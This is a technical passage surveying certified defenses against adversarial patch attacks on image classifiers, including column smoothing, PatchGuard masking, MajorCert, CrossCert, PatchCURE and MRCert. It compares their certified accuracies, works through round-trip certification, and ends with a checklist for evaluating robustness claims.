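PatchGuard, the defense by Xiang and colleagues, changes how the votes are counted. For each class, it finds the window of Δ neighboring strips that contains the most votes for that class, ignores those votes, and adds up the rest. It then predicts the class with the highest remaining total. PatchGuard does this for every image, with or without a patch, so it ignores some good votes.

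PatchGuard prevents a patch from giving a rival class extra votes by removing the window where that class has the most votes. Suppose the rival has t votes outside the window the patch touches, and the attacker gives it e votes inside. The removed window holds e′ votes, and e′ is at least e because the touched window is one of the candidates for removal. The rival ends up with t + e − e′ votes, which is at most t.

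The correct class can lose the votes in two windows, one to the attacker and then another to the mask. The certificate therefore requires that, for every patch position, the correct class still beats the rivals' untouched votes after both losses. In the dog example, a patch on columns 3 to 7 leaves 15 votes for dog and 6 for cat. The mask removes at most six more dog votes, so dog wins by at least 9 to 6, compared with 15 to 14 under ordinary voting.

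On the same votes, masking certifies every image that the position test certifies, and sometimes others. The position test requires a lead of Δ outside the touched window. Masking only requires the lead to be at least the number of votes the correct class has in its best remaining window, which is at most Δ. But masking doesn't increase the maximum certifiable patch size, because even a unanimous vote can't be certified when two windows together cover all the strips.

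The published pseudocode withholds a certificate only if a rival's total is higher than the correct class's, so it certifies ties. A defender who counts whole votes should require a strict lead or account for the tie-breaking rule.

Xiang and colleagues tested masking on the column models of Levine and Feizi. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Dataset | Patch, share of the image | Basic rule | With masking |
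|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 44.4% / 17.7% | 44.1% / 19.7% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 44.4% / 14.0% | 43.6% / 15.7% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 44.4% / 11.2% | 43.0% / 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 83.9% / 68.9% | 84.7% / 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 83.9% / 56.2% | 84.6% / 57.7% |

On ImageNet, masking certifies 11% to 12% more images than the basic rule but lowers clean accuracy by up to 1.4 points. On CIFAR-10, clean and certified accuracy both rise slightly. In their 2026 paper on MRCert, Zhou and colleagues call the gain in clean accuracy marginal, citing the 0.8-point increase on CIFAR-10.

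Only part of the gain comes from masking, because each strip in these tests also contributed its softmax scores for all classes instead of a single vote. When Xiang and colleagues masked plain votes on CIFAR-10, they got 83.8% clean accuracy and 56.8% certified accuracy against the 2.4% patch. Masking alone therefore adds about 0.6 of the 1.5-point gain in certified accuracy, and the softmax scores add the rest. Masking certifies at least as many images as the position test, so the position test alone would probably add no more than about 0.6 points to this model, compared with the 3 points it added to BagCert.

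Masking adds very little running time. A column model took 388 milliseconds per image without it and 404 with it.

### The mask fixes the patch size

The defender has to choose the mask's size before classifying anything, and the certificates cover only patches up to that size. A larger patch can touch more strips than the mask removes, so some votes the attacker controls may still be counted, and the proof no longer holds. Ordinary voting doesn't require the defender to choose a patch size in advance.

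To be safe, a defender can choose a larger mask than necessary, but this somewhat lowers accuracy against small patches. Xiang and colleagues measured the loss with BagNet, a network that, like BagCert, classifies small square regions. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a mask sized for 3% patches certified 87.1% of images against 1% patches, compared with 89.0% for a mask of the right size. The larger mask also lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 94.8%. The loss in certified accuracy was greater on CIFAR-10, where a mask for 2.4% patches certified 58.9% of images against 0.4% patches, compared with 63.8% for the right mask. They don't give figures for column models, explaining that they report only the BagNet results where the two kinds of model behave very similarly.

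### Combining column, row and block classifiers

Zhou and colleagues (2023) apply the position test to three smoothed classifiers at once. Their method, MajorCert, trains a column, a row and a block classifier and returns the class that at least two of them predict.

The simplest certificate for this system would require at least two of the classifiers to have basic certificates for the same class. MajorCert can certify images that don't meet this requirement. For each patch position, it uses the position test to list every class that each classifier could return under attack. It then checks that every combination of these classes gives the same majority answer. Zhou and colleagues call this condition the majority invariant.

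Suppose all three classifiers answer "dog". A patch in the upper left could change the column classifier's answer, and a patch in the lower right could change the row classifier's, but no patch could change the block classifier's. The simple condition fails because only the block classifier has a certificate. However, no single patch can change more than one answer, so "dog" always keeps at least two of the three votes and the image gets a certificate.

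Zhou and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with strips of width 4, blocks of width 12 and a threshold of 0.3. They compared it with the single classifier that certified the most images with PatchGuard's masking, and also certified that classifier with the basic rule.

| Method | Clean, 2 × 2 patch | Certified | Clean, 5 × 5 patch | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 86.6% | 69.6% | 84.2% | 57.1% |
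| PatchGuard's masking | 87.3% | 69.7% | 84.5% | 57.2% |
| MajorCert | 88.1% | 71.1% | 88.1% | 57.8% |

They report that MajorCert improves certified accuracy 11 times as much as PatchGuard does. The ratio is correct, but the average gains are small, at 1.1 points for MajorCert and 0.1 for PatchGuard. They also found that masking helped the row classifier but not the column classifier, so the gain that Xiang and colleagues saw on columns may not carry over to other trained networks.

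MajorCert's main benefit is clean accuracy, which is 3.9 points higher than the basic rule's in the 5 by 5 test. However, its three classifiers together take 34 times as many runs per CIFAR-10 image as column smoothing alone. Levine and Feizi got the same gain in clean accuracy with no extra runs by widening the strips from 4 to 6 pixels, though this lowered certified accuracy.

### Using the position test to trigger warnings

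*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the position test for a weaker guarantee called certified detection. The system may give a wrong answer under attack, but it must then issue a warning. CrossCert runs a smoothed classifier alongside a masking defense, which covers parts of the image and checks whether the answer changes. It warns the user if the two disagree or if the masking defense can't settle on an answer.

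For every patch position, the position test lists the wrong classes that a patch there could make the smoothed classifier return. Zhou and colleagues derive a similar list for the masking defense. If the two lists share no class at any position, a patch can't make both defenses give the same wrong answer without a warning. A simpler version, CrossCert-base, uses only the yes-or-no certificates of the two defenses.

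The lists certified more images in every test. With vision transformers and 2% patches on ImageNet, the share of images with a correct answer and a detection certificate rose from 61.07% to 63.15%. On CIFAR-10 with 2.4% patches, it rose from 90.75% to 91.57%. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, which has small images like CIFAR-10's but 100 classes. The share for a ResNet-50 rose from 68.47% to 78.74% against 0.4% patches, though Zhou and colleagues suspect that their settings for that network were poor. These gains come from the lists for both defenses, and the paper doesn't measure the position test's contribution separately.

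CrossCert also certifies that some images will keep their correct answer under attack without causing a warning. This certificate still requires the smoothed classifier to meet the basic rule, and the share of such images is 39.52% in both versions on ImageNet with 2% patches. The proof works with any valid certificate for the smoothed classifier, so using the position test there could raise that figure but not lower it.

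## Certified accuracy achieved on standard datasets

The first column classifier for ImageNet, in 2020, certified about 14% of test images against a patch covering 2% of the image. By 2022, the best one certified 42% with the same counting proof, because of better networks and training. Comparing such figures also requires knowing the clean accuracy, the patch's share of the image and the set of test images.

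### Reading a published figure

Certified accuracy needs to be read alongside clean accuracy, because a useless classifier can be perfectly robust. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a network that returns the same class for every image. All of its predictions can be certified, but on CIFAR-10 it would score 10% on both clean and certified accuracy. Real classifiers with similar certified accuracy can also differ widely in clean accuracy. In Levine and Feizi's tuning results for CIFAR-10, column widths of 1 and 9 give certified accuracies of 50.9% and 50.0%, but clean accuracies of 72.6% and 91.3%.

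Clean accuracy alone is also a poor guide to certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's classifier using 125 random pixels had the same clean accuracy as their final column classifier, 83.82%, but provided no certificates.

Patch sizes on images of different sizes are comparable only as shares of the image. A 42 by 42 patch in a 299-pixel-wide image and a 32 by 32 patch in a 224-pixel-wide image both cover about 2%. With the usual column widths of 25 and 19 pixels, certification requires the top class to lead by 44% and 45% of the votes, respectively, so the two tests are about equally hard. In the smaller image, a 42 by 42 patch would cover 3.5% and require a lead of 54%.

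Levine and Feizi give the 299-pixel size only for the earlier attack whose patch they adopted, not for their own ImageNet test. But their certified accuracy of 13.9% is consistent with a 2% patch, since the PatchGuard paper lists column smoothing at 14.0% for that patch size.

Certified accuracy falls as patches grow. The best column classifier that Chen and colleagues trained on ImageNet certifies 47.4% of images against 1% patches, 41.7% against 2% patches and 37.3% against 3% patches. They certified about 17% of images against patches covering 10% of the image. Clean accuracy is 78.6% throughout.

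Chen and colleagues' comparison of defenses on CIFAR-10 almost certainly gives the wrong patch size for column smoothing. It lists column smoothing at 56.2% certified accuracy against 4 by 4 patches, which cover 1.6% of the image. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists the same 56.2% against 5 by 5 patches, which cover 2.4%, and Levine and Feizi's own result against 5 by 5 patches was 57.58%. Column smoothing certified 68.9% of images against 2 by 2 patches, so it would probably certify about 60% against 4 by 4 patches. Chen and colleagues' best classifier, at 76.4%, would then lead by about 16 points instead of 20.

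Differences in the network and its training can also distort a comparison. Lyu and colleagues compare their vision transformer with the ResNet-50 from 2020, but Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 differently and certified 10 percentage points more of the images. The comparison by Lyu and colleagues therefore mixes the effect of the defense with that of the network.

Tuning on the test images can also raise the reported accuracy by chance, but the effect is small if there are many images. Chen and colleagues compared several strip widths and training variants on the same 50,000 ImageNet images they used for their final figure. The standard error on that many images is about 0.2 points, so picking the best result can't have raised the figure much. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 images for their ImageNet test. At that size the standard error is 1.1 points, and picking the best of several settings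 could easily add a point.

### The 2020 results against interval bound propagation

When Levine and Feizi introduced column smoothing, the only certified patch defense they could compare it with was Chiang and colleagues' method, which uses interval bound propagation. This method starts from the range of values each pixel could take under attack and calculates, layer by layer, the range each number inside the network could take. It certifies an image if the correct class scores higher than every other class for all values in these ranges.

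| Dataset | Patch | Share of the image | Interval method, certified | Clean | Column smoothing, certified | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 × 5 | 3.2% | 60.4% | 92.0% | 52.44% | 96.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 5 | 2.4% | 30.3% | 47.8% | 57.58% | 83.82% |
| ImageNet | 42 × 42 | 2.0% | could not run | could not run | 13.9% | 44.6% |

On CIFAR-10, column smoothing certified 27 points more images. Its certified accuracy is even higher than the interval method's clean accuracy.

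Most of the gain comes from classifying more images correctly. Of the images each method classified correctly, the interval method certified 63% and column smoothing certified 69%. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) explain in *PatchCleanser* that interval bound propagation makes training extremely computationally demanding, which limits it to small networks and low-resolution images. Column smoothing can use any network that can classify an image from a strip of it.

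This limitation matters much less on MNIST, which is easy enough for a small network, and the interval method's certified accuracy there was 8 points higher than column smoothing's. Column smoothing had 4.5 points higher clean accuracy, but it certified only 54% of the images it classified correctly, partly because empty strips contribute no votes.

On ImageNet, the certified accuracy of 13.9% is about the same as the 14% accuracy that Local Gradients Smoothing, the uncertified defense, kept when Chiang and colleagues attacked it. A stronger attack could lower that 14%, but the 13.9% is a guaranteed minimum against every patch of the stated size on the images Levine and Feizi tested.

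### Attacking the column classifier

Levine and Feizi also attacked their column classifier on CIFAR-10 with patches.

Attackers usually find a patch by following the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's output. This doesn't work on vote counts, since a small change to a pixel usually leaves every vote the same. Levine and Feizi replaced the votes with the network's softmax scores, averaged over all strips of the attacked image x′:

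N_c(x′) = (F_c(x′, 0) + F_c(x′, 1) + … + F_c(x′, w − 1)) / w.

They then searched for the patch that minimizes N_y(x′), the average score of the true class y, by maximizing −log N_y(x′).

Levine and Feizi attacked the smoothed classifier on 500 test images, using strips of width 4 and a threshold of 0.3. They ran 80 searches per image, each starting with random pixels at a random position and lasting 150 steps. Each step moved every pixel value in the patch by 0.05 in the direction that lowered the true class's average score. A patch can lower this average without changing the outcome of the vote, so they also counted the real votes after every step and recorded a success only if the smoothed classifier's answer was wrong.

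The column classifier was much more accurate under this attack than an undefended ResNet-18, and its accuracy stayed above the certified accuracy, as the theorem requires. The paper plots these accuracies but does not list the numbers.

True robust accuracy is the accuracy under the worst possible patch. It is at least the certified accuracy, since some robust images may not be certified, and at most the accuracy under attack, since the attack may not find a patch that works.

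PatchCURE, another certified defense, masks parts of the image and has a certified accuracy of 53.4% on clean test images. In their 2026 paper on MRCert, Zhou and colleagues tested it on 500 ImageNet images to which they had added 32 by 32 patches using Levine and Feizi's procedure. PatchCURE classified 62.2% of these images correctly, while the undefended network classified none correctly. If the 500 images are typical, PatchCURE's true robust accuracy is between about 53% and 62%, which is at most about 9 points above its certified accuracy. The upper bound is probably too high, because Zhou and colleagues tested their own defense on the same patched images and so can't have tailored the patches to PatchCURE.

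Levine and Feizi's attack could also have missed patches that fool the column classifier. A 5 by 5 patch has 784 possible positions on a CIFAR-10 image, and their 80 searches covered at most 80 of them. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy could narrow if a more thorough attack lowered the first or the position test raised the second.

An attack can also test the software, because if it changes the prediction on even one certified image, the program contains a mistake, such as a hit count that is too low. Finding no such image doesn't prove that the program is correct.

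### ImageNet figures in 2026

The next table compares defenses against 32 by 32 patches on ImageNet pictures 224 pixels wide. The first three rows are the voting defenses that Zhou and colleagues list in the MRCert paper.

| Defense | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT, Salman and colleagues | voting | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| VIP, Li et al. | voting | 70.8% | 41.4% |
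| CrossCert's voting defender, Zhou and colleagues | voting | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| Column smoothing with reconstruction training, Chen and colleagues | voting | 78.6% | 41.7% |
| PatchCURE | masking | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer, Xiang and colleagues | masking | 83.9% | 62.1% |

Voting defenses have hardly improved since 2022. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues still used CrossCert's 2024 voting defender as the state of the art in smoothing. That defender certifies slightly fewer images than Chen and colleagues' 2022 classifier, and its clean accuracy is 7 points lower.

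Certified accuracy can be higher under the weaker guarantee that the true class stays among the top k predictions. Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached up to 57.3% under this guarantee against 96 by 96 pixel patches, which cover 18% of the image.

Unlike column smoothing, masking defenses show the network nearly the whole image and hide only a region large enough to cover a patch. PatchCleanser places such a mask at many positions, chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch. If the network's predictions disagree, PatchCleanser takes each masked image whose prediction differs from the majority and adds a second mask at each position in turn. If the first mask hides the patch, the prediction should stay the same wherever the second mask goes, so PatchCleanser returns a prediction that does. An image is certified if the network classifies it correctly under every pair of masks.

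Masking does much better than voting, even on the same network. Zhou and colleagues built CrossCert's voting defender and PatchCURE, which uses masking, on the same vision transformer, and PatchCURE was 10 points better on clean accuracy and 12 points better on certified accuracy. The certified gap was about the same with 16 by 16 patches, at 63.5% against 50.9%. On CIFAR-10, enlarged to 224 pixels, PatchCURE certified 80.9% of images against 32 by 32 patches and the voting defender certified 68.6%. Voting does worse because it relies on narrow strips and needs wide margins. Masking is therefore the better choice for a single square patch of known size on a clean image, but this comparison doesn't cover images that may already contain a patch.

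Lyu and colleagues report an even higher certified accuracy, 75.5%, for CertMask, but their proofs don't support it. CertMask uses a single round of masks, placed so that at least k of them fully hide any patch. If the predictions differ and one class appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class. The theorems prove only that enough masks cover the patch, not that this rule gives the right answer under attack. Suppose k is 6, and 6 of 100 masks hide the patch and lead to the correct class. If another mask that hides only part of the patch also leads to the correct class, that class appears seven times. CertMask then returns the majority class, and an attacker who controls the other 93 predictions can choose that class.

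## What a certificate means for an image received in use

Researchers compute certified accuracy on clean test images whose labels they know. A classifier in use receives images without labels, and someone may already have put a patch on them. Column smoothing can still certify such an image, which guarantees that the classifier's answer is the same as it would have been without the patch. However, a patch can also prevent certification, so under attack the classifier may certify far fewer images than its certified accuracy suggests.

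### Certifying an image that may carry a patch

The defender receives an image z and has no separate copy of the clean image x, which is the picture the camera would have taken without a patch. Under the threat model, z either equals x or differs from it only inside one m by m square.

The defender counts the votes on z and applies the theorem to them. If z passes, every image that differs from z only inside one m by m square gets the same answer as z. The clean image x differs from z only inside such a square, so it gets the same answer.

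*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced this use of the certificate for models that label every pixel of an image, for example as road or sky. The argument also holds for whole-image classifiers and for sharper certificates such as the position test, because it relies only on the fact that undoing a patch is also a change inside one square.

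An attacker can't forge a certificate. Image B in the earlier table had 20 votes for dog and 9 for cat, and a patch could touch 8 strips. The worst attack moves 8 votes from dog to cat, so cat wins 17 to 12, but its lead of 5 is less than the 16 needed for a certificate. In general, an attacker who overturns an answer can give the new winner a margin of at most 2Δ minus the old margin, which is never enough for a certificate.

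An attacker can remove a certificate, though. Image A had 24 votes for dog and 5 for cat, enough for a certificate. The worst patch changes the count to 16 for dog and 13 for cat, so the answer is still dog, but the received image has no certificate. A missing certificate doesn't prove that there is a patch, since many clean images have none either.

Yatsura and colleagues point out that the argument fails for certified detection, which guarantees only a warning. A typical detector covers parts of the image with masks and warns if the prediction changes. Suppose the network classifies a clean image as "dog" but predicts "cat" when one mask hides the dog's head. An attacker can put a patch under that mask and design it so that the network predicts "cat" on the whole image and under all the other masks. All the predictions then agree, so the detector gives no warning. The guarantee covers only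 clean images on which the predictions already agree, and the defender can't check that without the clean image.

### The margin a clean image needs

A patch can lower the margin by up to 2Δ, and the received image needs a margin of 2Δ for its certificate. Every patched version of a clean image x therefore keeps a certificate if, for every other class c′,

n_c(x) ≥ n_c′(x) + 1[c > c′] + 4Δ.

On ImageNet images 224 pixels wide, with strips of width 19, a 32 by 32 patch touches 50 strips, so the clean image needs a lead of 200 out of 224 votes. A 16 by 16 patch touches 34 strips, so the required lead is 136.

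This stronger guarantee requires a margin of 4(m + s − 1), which is also the margin an ordinary certificate requires for a patch 2m + s − 1 pixels wide. A record of the largest patch each image can withstand is therefore enough to show which images have the guarantee. With strips 19 pixels wide, if a clean image is certified against 50 by 50 patches, every version of it with a 16 by 16 patch is still certified against 16 by 16 patches. For 32 by 32 patches, the clean image must be certified against 82 by 82 patches.

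This changes which strip width is best. Width 4 certified the most CIFAR-10 images against 5 by 5 patches, but at that width 4Δ is 32, so only a unanimous vote for airplane, the class that wins every tie, would be enough. A defender who wants received images to keep their certificates there needs strips of width 3 or less. On ImageNet with 32 by 32 patches, width 25 requires a lead of all 224 votes and width 37 requires 272, which is impossible. The usual width of 19 suits this purpose better than it suits ordinary certified accuracy.

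Researchers can't measure this guarantee by attacking test images, because they would have to find the worst patch for each one. Yatsura and colleagues instead check whether a clean image is safe against two patches at once, one that an attacker may already have added and one for the certificate to cover. Their segmentation method applies several masks, each leaving some columns of the image visible, and certifies a pixel if its label is the same under every mask. A patch affects at most two masks, so five masks are enough for one patch and nine for two. Each of the nine masks shows only about a ninth of the image. In what they call a toy example, with patches covering 0.1% of the image, the method certified the correct label for 42% of pixels in ADE20K, a dataset of labeled scenes.

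### Round-trip certified accuracy

Zhou and colleagues measure this stronger guarantee for image classifiers in their paper on MRCert. Their measure, round-trip certified accuracy, is the share of clean test images that the defense classifies correctly and for which every patched version would also get the correct answer and a certificate. The next table gives their ImageNet results for a voting defense with strips of width 19. The margins are for a defender who classifies all 224 strips.

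| Guarantee for the clean image | Patch | Lead needed, of 224 votes | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch changes the correct answer | 16 × 16 | 68 | 50.9% |
| No patch changes the correct answer | 32 × 32 | 100 | 41.2% |
| No patch changes the answer or removes the certificate | 16 × 16 | 136 | 30.5% |
| No patch changes the answer or removes the certificate | 32 × 32 | 200 | 12.1% |

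The relevant figure depends on how the system uses certificates. If it always acts on the answer, the 41.2% applies. If it acts only on certified answers and sends the rest to a person, an attacker with a 32 by 32 patch could leave it acting on only about 12% of images, plus any that it certifies with a wrong answer. The attack would add no wrong answers, but could overwhelm the people who check the rest.

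The 12.1% is a lower bound for the worst possible patches. Real patches may remove fewer certificates, but there is no figure for how many, because Zhou and colleagues didn't attack the voting defense.

### Why two masks can't certify an attacked image

PatchCleanser and PatchCURE have higher certified accuracy than voting defenses, but they can't certify an image that has been successfully attacked. For an image with no known label, their test requires the network to predict the same class on the whole image and under every pair of masks.

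Suppose a clean image passes with the answer "dog", and a patch then changes the network's answer on the whole image to "toaster". At least one mask hides the patch completely. Under that mask, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the network still answers "dog". Because this differs from "toaster", the attacked image isn't certified. PatchCleanser can still recover "dog", but the user can't tell this guaranteed answer from an unguaranteed one.

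Zhou and colleagues confirmed this on their 500 patched ImageNet images. With 16 by 16 patches, PatchCURE certified the correct answer for 12.8% of the images, none of which had fooled the undefended network. With 32 by 32 patches, which fooled the undefended network every time, it certified none. Using more masks doesn't help if the test includes the answer on the whole image.

MRCert drops that requirement when it detects a patch. It first checks whether the network's answer on the whole image stays the same under every pair of masks. If it doesn't, MRCert looks for a single mask under which the network's answer stays the same when any two more masks are added, and returns that answer. It certifies the answer only if it also stays the same under any three additional masks. The first mask hides the patch already in the image. The certificate has to allow for a second patch, which one of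 the other three masks can hide, and the remaining two check the result.

A clean image has the round-trip guarantee if the network gives the same answer on the whole image and under any four masks. Large masks make this hard, as the round-trip certified accuracies show. Zhou and colleagues resized all images to 224 by 224 pixels.

| Dataset | Patch | Voting defense | MRCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16 × 16 | 30.5% | 38.7% |
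| ImageNet | 32 × 32 | 12.1% | 15.6% |
| ImageNette | 16 × 16 | 80.5% | 87.4% |
| ImageNette | 32 × 32 | 57.3% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 × 16 | 56.9% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 28.6% | 28.2% |

MRCert does better in every comparison except on CIFAR-10 with the larger patch, where the two methods are about equal, and it also has higher clean accuracy. On the attacked ImageNet images, it certified the correct answer for 44.2% with 16 by 16 patches and 24.8% with 32 by 32 patches. Both figures are above its round-trip certified accuracy, as the theory predicts, although the attack targeted the undefended network rather than MRCert. Certifying the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one GPU, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

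### What no certificate covers

A certificate guarantees that the received image gets the same answer as the clean image would, but that answer may be wrong. Levine and Feizi warn that users may become overconfident if they confuse robustness with correctness.

An attacker can also add a certificate to a wrong answer. Suppose image B really shows a cat, so the classifier's 20 votes for dog are wrong. The clean image has no certificate. If eight of the nine cat votes come from neighboring strips, a patch there could change all eight to dog. Dog would then have 28 votes, horse 3 and cat 1, and the wrong answer would get a certificate. Zhou and colleagues consider this a particular danger for voting defenses because these defenses have lower clean accuracy, which gives attackers more mistakes to exploit.

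A patch larger than m touches more strips than the proof allows for. The defender therefore needs an upper limit on the patch's size in the image, not its size on the object, because a sticker looks about twice as wide from half the distance.

A patch can also cover a small object completely, so that not even a person could label it, as Yatsura and colleagues note. If the only dog in a picture fits inside an m by m square, a certificate for "dog" means that the classifier would still answer "dog" with the animal painted over, so it must be relying on the background.

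**Several patches.** Two patches that are far enough apart touch 2Δ strips, so a certificate against both requires a margin of 4Δ. If d < s − 1 pixel columns separate them, some strips touch both patches, and the number of strips touched falls to 2m + d + s − 1. If one patch is directly above the other, they touch only Δ strips, so an ordinary column certificate covers them.

For N patches, the required margin is at most 2NΔ. With strips of width 19 on ImageNet, two patches of 48 by 48 pixels would require a lead of 264 votes, but only 224 are cast. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the voting defense certified no image against two patches of that size or larger. PatchCURE certified none either.

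If the received image may already carry two patches, it needs a margin of 4Δ to be certified. The clean image needs a margin of 8Δ to guarantee that the image can still be certified after the patches are added. With strips of width 19, a margin of 8Δ is possible only for patches up to 9 by 9 pixels, except for the class that wins every tie.

Small changes over the whole image reach every strip, so the attacker could affect every vote, and no margin is large enough to guarantee the prediction. Levine and Feizi worried that column smoothing might be unusually vulnerable to such changes for this reason. In their test on CIFAR-10, it lost some accuracy compared with an undefended network, but they describe the difference as not dramatic. They tried only one kind of attack, with 50 steps that each changed a pixel value by half a level on the 0–255 brightness scale, and a stronger attack might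 do more damage.

A physical sticker can also cause changes outside its square. A bright sticker may make the camera darken the whole picture, and image compression can spread the sticker's edges into neighboring pixels. A defender can allow for blurred edges by choosing a larger patch size m, but a change in exposure falls outside the threat model.

### Do the guarantees depend on where the patch is?

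Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) write in *Filtered-ViT* that the guarantees of column and block smoothing depend on assumptions about patch size and placement that don't always hold in practice. They are right about size, but the guarantee doesn't depend on placement, because the proof allows the patch to start at any pixel column and uses the largest hit count over all positions. They may have been thinking of damage spread over several regions, which they mention as common in medical images. That would break the assumption about the number of patches.

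The experiments restrict patch placement much more than the theorem does. They put one to four patches only in the corners of ImageNet images, which is an easy case for column smoothing. With strips of width 19 that wrap around the image edge, four 23 by 23 patches in the corners act like one band 46 pixels wide and touch 64 strips. Two such patches in the worst places would touch 82.

The reported robust accuracy of Salman and colleagues' method fell from 43.8% with one patch to 31.2% with four. Its reported clean accuracy also fell, from 77.8% to 63.3%. The number of patches can't affect a fixed classifier's accuracy on images without patches, so the comparison is weak evidence.

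Filtered-ViT shows how an extra step can invalidate a certificate. It smooths the whole image with a filter before cutting it into strips. Each filtered pixel depends on a window of up to 7 by 7 pixels, so a patch can affect pixels up to three columns beyond its edge. The defender could allow for this by replacing the patch width m with m + 6. But the filter also weights pixels by attention scores, which measure how much each part of the image matters to the network. If the network computes these scores from the whole image, a patch can change every strip, and the usual count of strips it can affect is far too low. Leaving out the scores would avoid this problem, and it lowered robust accuracy by only 3.4 points in the paper's tests.

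### Checking a claimed certificate

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification methods, and that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can be a security risk. The following checks cover the main ways a claim about column or block smoothing can be misleading.

1. Find out what the certificate promises. It may be an unchanged answer, only a warning, or only that the true class stays among the top few.
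2. Write down the patch size in pixels, the size of the image it refers to, and the number of patches. For columns, ask about the widest patch an attacker could use, since height doesn't matter.
3. Recompute the hit count by trying every patch position, using the program's actual strip positions and its treatment of the image edges. Check that the required margin is twice that number, or that the program runs the position test.
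4. Look for any step that uses the whole image before the blanking, such as filtering or adjusting brightness. To test for one, change a square of a test image and compare the votes on the strips that don't touch it. Every one of those votes should stay the same.
5. Ask whether the program tried every ablation or only a sample. If it used a sample, ask for the error probability.
6. Ask for the clean accuracy, the number of test images and whether anyone tuned the settings on them.
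7. If the system will treat certified and uncertified answers differently, ask for the round-trip certified accuracy.
8. Ask what share of the certified answers on clean test images are wrong. Certified accuracy leaves these out, and an attacker can raise the share by adding certificates to mistakes.
9. Find out what happens to images without a certificate, and whether that fallback could cope if an attacker removed most of the certificates.
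10. Attack some certified images within the stated limits. If even one answer changes, the proof or the program contains an error.
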